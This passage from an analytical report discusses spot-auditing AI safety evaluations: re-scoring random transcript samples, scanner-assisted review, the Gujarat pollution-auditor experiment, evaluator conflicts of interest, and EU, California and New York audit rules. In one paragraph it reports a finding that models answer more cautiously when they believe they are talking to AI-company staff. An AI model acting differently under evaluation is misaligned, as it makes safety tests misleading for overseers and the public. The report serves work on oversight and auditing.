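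The published statement should give the numbers along with the verdict. In the example, it could say that the auditor re-scored 200 failures drawn at random from the 920 recorded and found that nine had been scored wrongly. It should also give the model version, the scoring rule, and the chance that the audit would have missed an error of the stated size. If the auditor only re-scored transcripts, the statement should say so, because readers might otherwise assume that someone had tested the model again.

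Such a statement goes out of date when the model changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A new harness that doubles the success rate would be a reason to withdraw the statement, even if the original count was correct.

### Cost

Re-scoring mainly takes reading time. Many of the transcripts in the AI Security Institute's review had more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 40 minutes to read one that long, or about 130 hours to read 200. Reading all 920 recorded failures would take over 600 hours.

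The cost of fresh runs depends on how many tokens they use. The institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so 600 attempts would use at most 1.5 billion and cost at most $7,500, assuming a price of $5 per million. Mohl and colleagues cite longer evaluations that use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. Even at the lower figure, 600 runs would cost $300,000 at the same price, and the transcripts would be too long for anyone to read in full.

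AI scanners can do much of the reading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used AI tools to find cheating in its own evaluations. Mohl and colleagues built scanners that found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random reading would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some flaws, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The human reviewers who judged that accuracy could see what the scanners had flagged, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often than they otherwise would have.

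A scanner is therefore most useful for deciding which transcripts people should read. Suppose it scans all 920 recorded failures and flags 60, of which 20 were recorded wrongly. Reviewers read all 60, plus 100 chosen at random from the 860 that the scanner passed. The other 20 wrongly recorded failures are among those 860, so the reviewers should find about two of them. Each one they find represents 8.6 transcripts, so the estimated total is about 40. The reviewers read 160 transcripts instead of 200 and have a much better chance of finding clear examples. The random sample protects against a developer that has learned what the scanner overlooks.

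### Confidentiality and hazardous content

Transcripts can reveal a developer's prompts, its tools and the abilities of a model it hasn't released. Re-scoring limits the exposure, since the auditor sees only the sampled transcripts and can read them on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest publishing a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

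Redaction gives the developer a chance to soften the findings. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. A company has good reasons to check a report for trade secrets. To keep this check from affecting the verdict, the auditor and the developer could agree on the wording of the statement before the draw, with blanks for the numbers. The developer could then ask the auditor to remove technical details but not the error count.

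Hazardous content makes some tests harder to audit than others. When a reviewer finds a success wrongly scored as a failure in a hacking test, the transcript contains a working attack. In a test of biological weapons knowledge, it could contain instructions that very few people should read. The auditor then needs reviewers with expertise and security clearance, and there may not be many of them. A specialist government laboratory, such as the one that tested *Apertus 1.5*, could do the re-scoring and report only the number of errors.

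Fresh runs add the risk that the model will do harm during the test, so an auditor should usually re-score first and re-run only if the transcripts leave doubts they can't resolve. Fresh elicitation needs the most caution, because the auditor deliberately tries to bring out the dangerous ability, perhaps with a version of the model that never refuses. In October 2026, UK AISI published an update on how it had made its environment for such tests more secure and what work remained.

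## Who should audit, and who checks the auditor?

A spot audit is only useful if the auditor honestly reports what the sample contains. Private auditors often have a reason not to, because the company they check also hires and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how far auditors there misreported pollution, then tested a different way of hiring, paying and checking them.

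### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

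Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. They kept the old arrangement for one group and made four changes for the other during 2009 and 2010.

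1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund. In the first year, the fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These repeat measurements are called backchecks. Auditors knew the 20% rate, but the visits themselves were unannounced.
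4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Even a 20% backcheck rate is a substantial threat, because one audit team could take on up to 15 plants. If a team invented the readings at ten plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would be backchecked.

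To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, put the differences on a common scale and averaged them. As in the mean-discrepancy test for the fishing company, averaging largely cancels out honest differences, such as those caused by day-to-day changes in pollution.

#### What the backchecks found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at some plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. Auditors under that arrangement had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did.

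The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit. Of their particle readings, 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The backchecks would have bunched too if the cause were innocent, such as plants spending just enough on filters to stay legal.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old arrangement falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. On average, auditors under the old arrangement reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the new arrangement reduced that gap by about 70%. Some false reporting remained, as 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new arrangement were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

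Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants where they faced the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Comparing the same firms' readings with backchecks pointed the same way, but the estimate was less precise and could have been due to chance.

#### The effect on pollution

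About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those extreme readings are genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

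The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The worst polluters accounted for the drop in air and water pollution, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant's reading was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up. This fits the deterrence theory described earlier, in which detection matters only if a penalty follows.

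#### Why nobody can say which change worked

The experiment applied all four changes to the same plants, so it measured only their combined effect. The sample was too small to test each one on a separate group. The changes also depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, or take bribes from the plant. Backchecks would do less if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

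Accuracy pay may have improved auditors' reporting. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But every auditor in the scheme got the new pay at once, so this isn't experimental evidence, and something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks may also have helped, though the evidence is tentative. Audit firms whose clients had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants too.

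Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could weaken after two years, for instance if the backcheck staff began to collude with the auditors.

### Backchecking an AI auditor

The same idea would work for the hacking test in the previous section. Suppose the auditor re-scores 200 recorded failures and finds that nine were really successes, but reports only two to please the developer. If a second team then re-scores 40 of the other 198 transcripts, chosen at random, it has an 80% chance of drawing at least one of the seven unreported successes.

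An honest auditor also makes mistakes. Reviewers who spot 80% of errors would overlook about two of the nine, and the second team would have a 36% chance of drawing at least one of those two. A single overlooked error is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Pooling several audits gives stronger evidence. After three audits like this one, the second team would on average have found about four errors that the lenient auditor left out, but only about one that the honest auditor missed. However, there are few AI developers and few audits, so it could take years to build a convincing record against an auditor.

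The auditor should submit its verdicts on all 200 before learning which ones the second team will check, just as the developer commits to its transcripts before the draw. The second team also needs to be independent. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they could never compete for work from the plants they visited. For AI, the second team could come from a government laboratory or an evaluator that agreed never to work for the developer.

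### Who evaluates AI models in 2026

Outside evaluations of AI models resemble Gujarat's old arrangement in some ways. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

| | Gujarat, old arrangement | Gujarat, new arrangement | AI evaluations in 2026 |
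|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | It varies, and some evaluators refuse payment from developers |
| Who sees the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Often the public, sometimes after the developer has reviewed it |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Nobody | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody as a matter of routine |

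Auditors can have conflicts of interest even when the companies they audit don't pay them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since introduced a conflict-of-interest policy.

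METR deserves credit for making this public. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks them to disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under. One such disclosure shows how little time some evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator at another non-profit, Palisade Research, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release is common.

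Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames the developers' bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on 20 days may lose access, and only a few companies have models worth evaluating this way, whereas auditors in Gujarat could find another factory. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputation, but that this hasn't reliably kept audits honest in the United States.

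Evaluators also partly defend the current system. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency is poor overall but evaluation results are still among the best evidence about the safety of AI systems. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with developers during their careers. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, so a rule against all ties to developers might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

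Assigning auditors at random would also be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same kind of readings. If only three organisations can test a model for biological weapons knowledge, and all three depend on the same developers for access, choosing one at random achieves little. Re-scoring transcripts of hacking tests takes less specialised knowledge, so more auditors could share that work. A central fund seems easier to copy, because a handful of wealthy developers could pay a fixed levy into it.

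### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

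This would be much better than four business days. An evaluator who works at the company for months can learn which logs exist, which evaluations never reached the published report and whom to ask about them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters more than access to documents, since an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. Random sampling partly solves this problem, because an auditor can learn a lot from 200 of a million transcripts. The auditor still needs the company's employees to explain what the transcripts mean and how the company compiled the list.

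But Chiodo also expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrust the company's right to redact, which Edwards expects it to use for political and commercial reasons. Agreeing on the wording of the statement before the draw, as suggested in the previous section, would leave the company less room to redact the result.

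Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation is the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Accenture could lose business by publishing a damaging finding, so it has the same kind of incentive that Gujarat's auditors had, though the arrangement may still produce honest reports.

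Embedding evaluators could also affect the tests. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. If a model mistakes an embedded evaluator for an employee, new runs could make it look slightly safer than it is with customers. Re-scoring stored transcripts wouldn't add to this bias, although the original runs may already contain it.

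Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that having people review random AI interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling does have that limit, but a spot audit is only meant to check results that the developer has already reported.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

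| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
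| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Random checks of evaluation records would probably fit best at AAL-2, where auditors begin to verify what the company tells them. A cooperative developer could also allow them at AAL-1. Re-scoring 200 transcripts requires access and time but no new technology. Proving that the transcripts are genuine and that the list is complete is much harder, and an auditor would need something like the attested hardware and independent logs described earlier, which are closer to what AAL-4 requires.

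The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but don't make central payment a condition.

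One proposal for checking the auditors is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of the audits that accounting firms perform on US-listed companies. Such a body could run backchecks, and it would see enough audits of different developers to notice an auditor that was always lenient.

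Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could benefit from greater demand for audits, which is a reason to welcome the suggestion that someone else should supervise the auditors, though not to dismiss the proposal.

### What laws and voluntary promises allow

A law can require an audit without giving the auditor the right to choose which records to see. For a spot audit, that right matters more than the requirement, because a developer that picks the transcripts can leave out the false ones.

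#### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce requests for documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine developers that refuse to cooperate. The Commission could presumably also request a list of evaluation runs, draw a random sample from it, and ask for those transcripts if it needed them to assess compliance, though the Act doesn't mention this kind of sampling.

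A private auditor has no such right unless the Commission appoints it. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. Developers that choose to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, however, agree to bring in independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as when they can't find anyone qualified. The code calls for developers to give these evaluators adequate access to the model, but it doesn't set out a procedure for sampling past results.

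#### California and New York

An early version of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, would have made independent audits compulsory from 2030. The bill's supporters dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In September 2026, California's governor signed two further laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of pressure, but Gujarat's auditors didn't need an explicit bonus for a clean report, because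 they knew they could lose next year's contract over a bad one.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor or give auditors a right to see records. It defines the audits it covers as checks of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), referred to whether a model met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The final wording fits an audit of test scores less naturally, although an auditor might sample some scores to see whether the controls worked.

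AB 1405, the companion law, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell the audits it covers. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. California can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the register, but neither law creates random backchecks, which can find a lenient auditor when nobody complains.

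New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

#### Voluntary commitments

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. The promise is voluntary and leaves many details open, including how much of each company's records the auditor would see.

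| Arrangement | Must a developer have an outside audit? | May the auditor draw its own sample of evaluation records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Probably, if the auditor is the Commission or acts for it |
| EU code of practice | Signatories commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions | Only if the developer agrees |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Only if the developer agrees |
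| New York RAISE Act | No | The Act gives private auditors no such right |
| White House accord | Signatories promise one | Not specified |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic has promised them | Possibly, given their access, but no explicit right |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's chief executive has expressed interest | Not specified |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be best placed to try a spot audit soon, since their staff-level access should include the transcripts. Anthropic could confirm this by stating that evaluators may choose any sample from a complete list of runs.

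A future US testing body would face the same questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that proposals for such a body don't settle who would pay for it, or whether it would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's permission. Some proposals are modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers, so they raise the same concern about who the auditor works for.

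### The case against mandatory audits

Gujarat is a good argument against simply making audits compulsory. Under the old system, the law required audits and threatened plants with closure, but the regulator itself didn't trust the resulting reports. Plants paid for audits, auditors invented readings, and the public could have believed that pollution was under control. A badly designed audit mandate for AI could have the same result on a larger scale.

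The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A developer that passes a narrow audit can also cite it in its defence when something goes wrong. Early versions of SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence against claims for injury or damage. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive.

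It may also be too early to write good rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed US federal framework lists third-party audits as an obligation without stating what must be in place first. Qualified auditors are scarce, and a sudden legal demand could fill the field with firms that can complete a checklist but don't know how to read a transcript. Rules written for today's tests could become outdated within months.

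Some opponents object more generally to the burden. Commenting on an earlier version of SB 813, Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presented voluntary cooperation as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation. The Business Software Alliance (2025), an industry group, opposed AB 1405 while it was before the legislature. Audits take up time that engineers could spend fixing problems, and each additional person with access to a model's weights or hacking transcripts might leak them.

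The main weakness of voluntary audits is that companies with something to hide can decline them. Even though Gujarat required audits, roughly 30% of plants submitted none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old arrangement, these plants included some of the dirtiest. A voluntary scheme gives a developer even more freedom to avoid an audit, or to allow one only for the models it is confident about.

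These objections are weaker against a narrow requirement that developers keep complete evaluation records and let an independent auditor re-score a random sample of them. This wouldn't require lawmakers to decide which tests are best or auditors to handle model weights, and it would cost little compared with new evaluations. It would also do nothing about weak tests or evaluations that the developer never ran, so a government that adopted it should not present compliance as proof that a model is safe.
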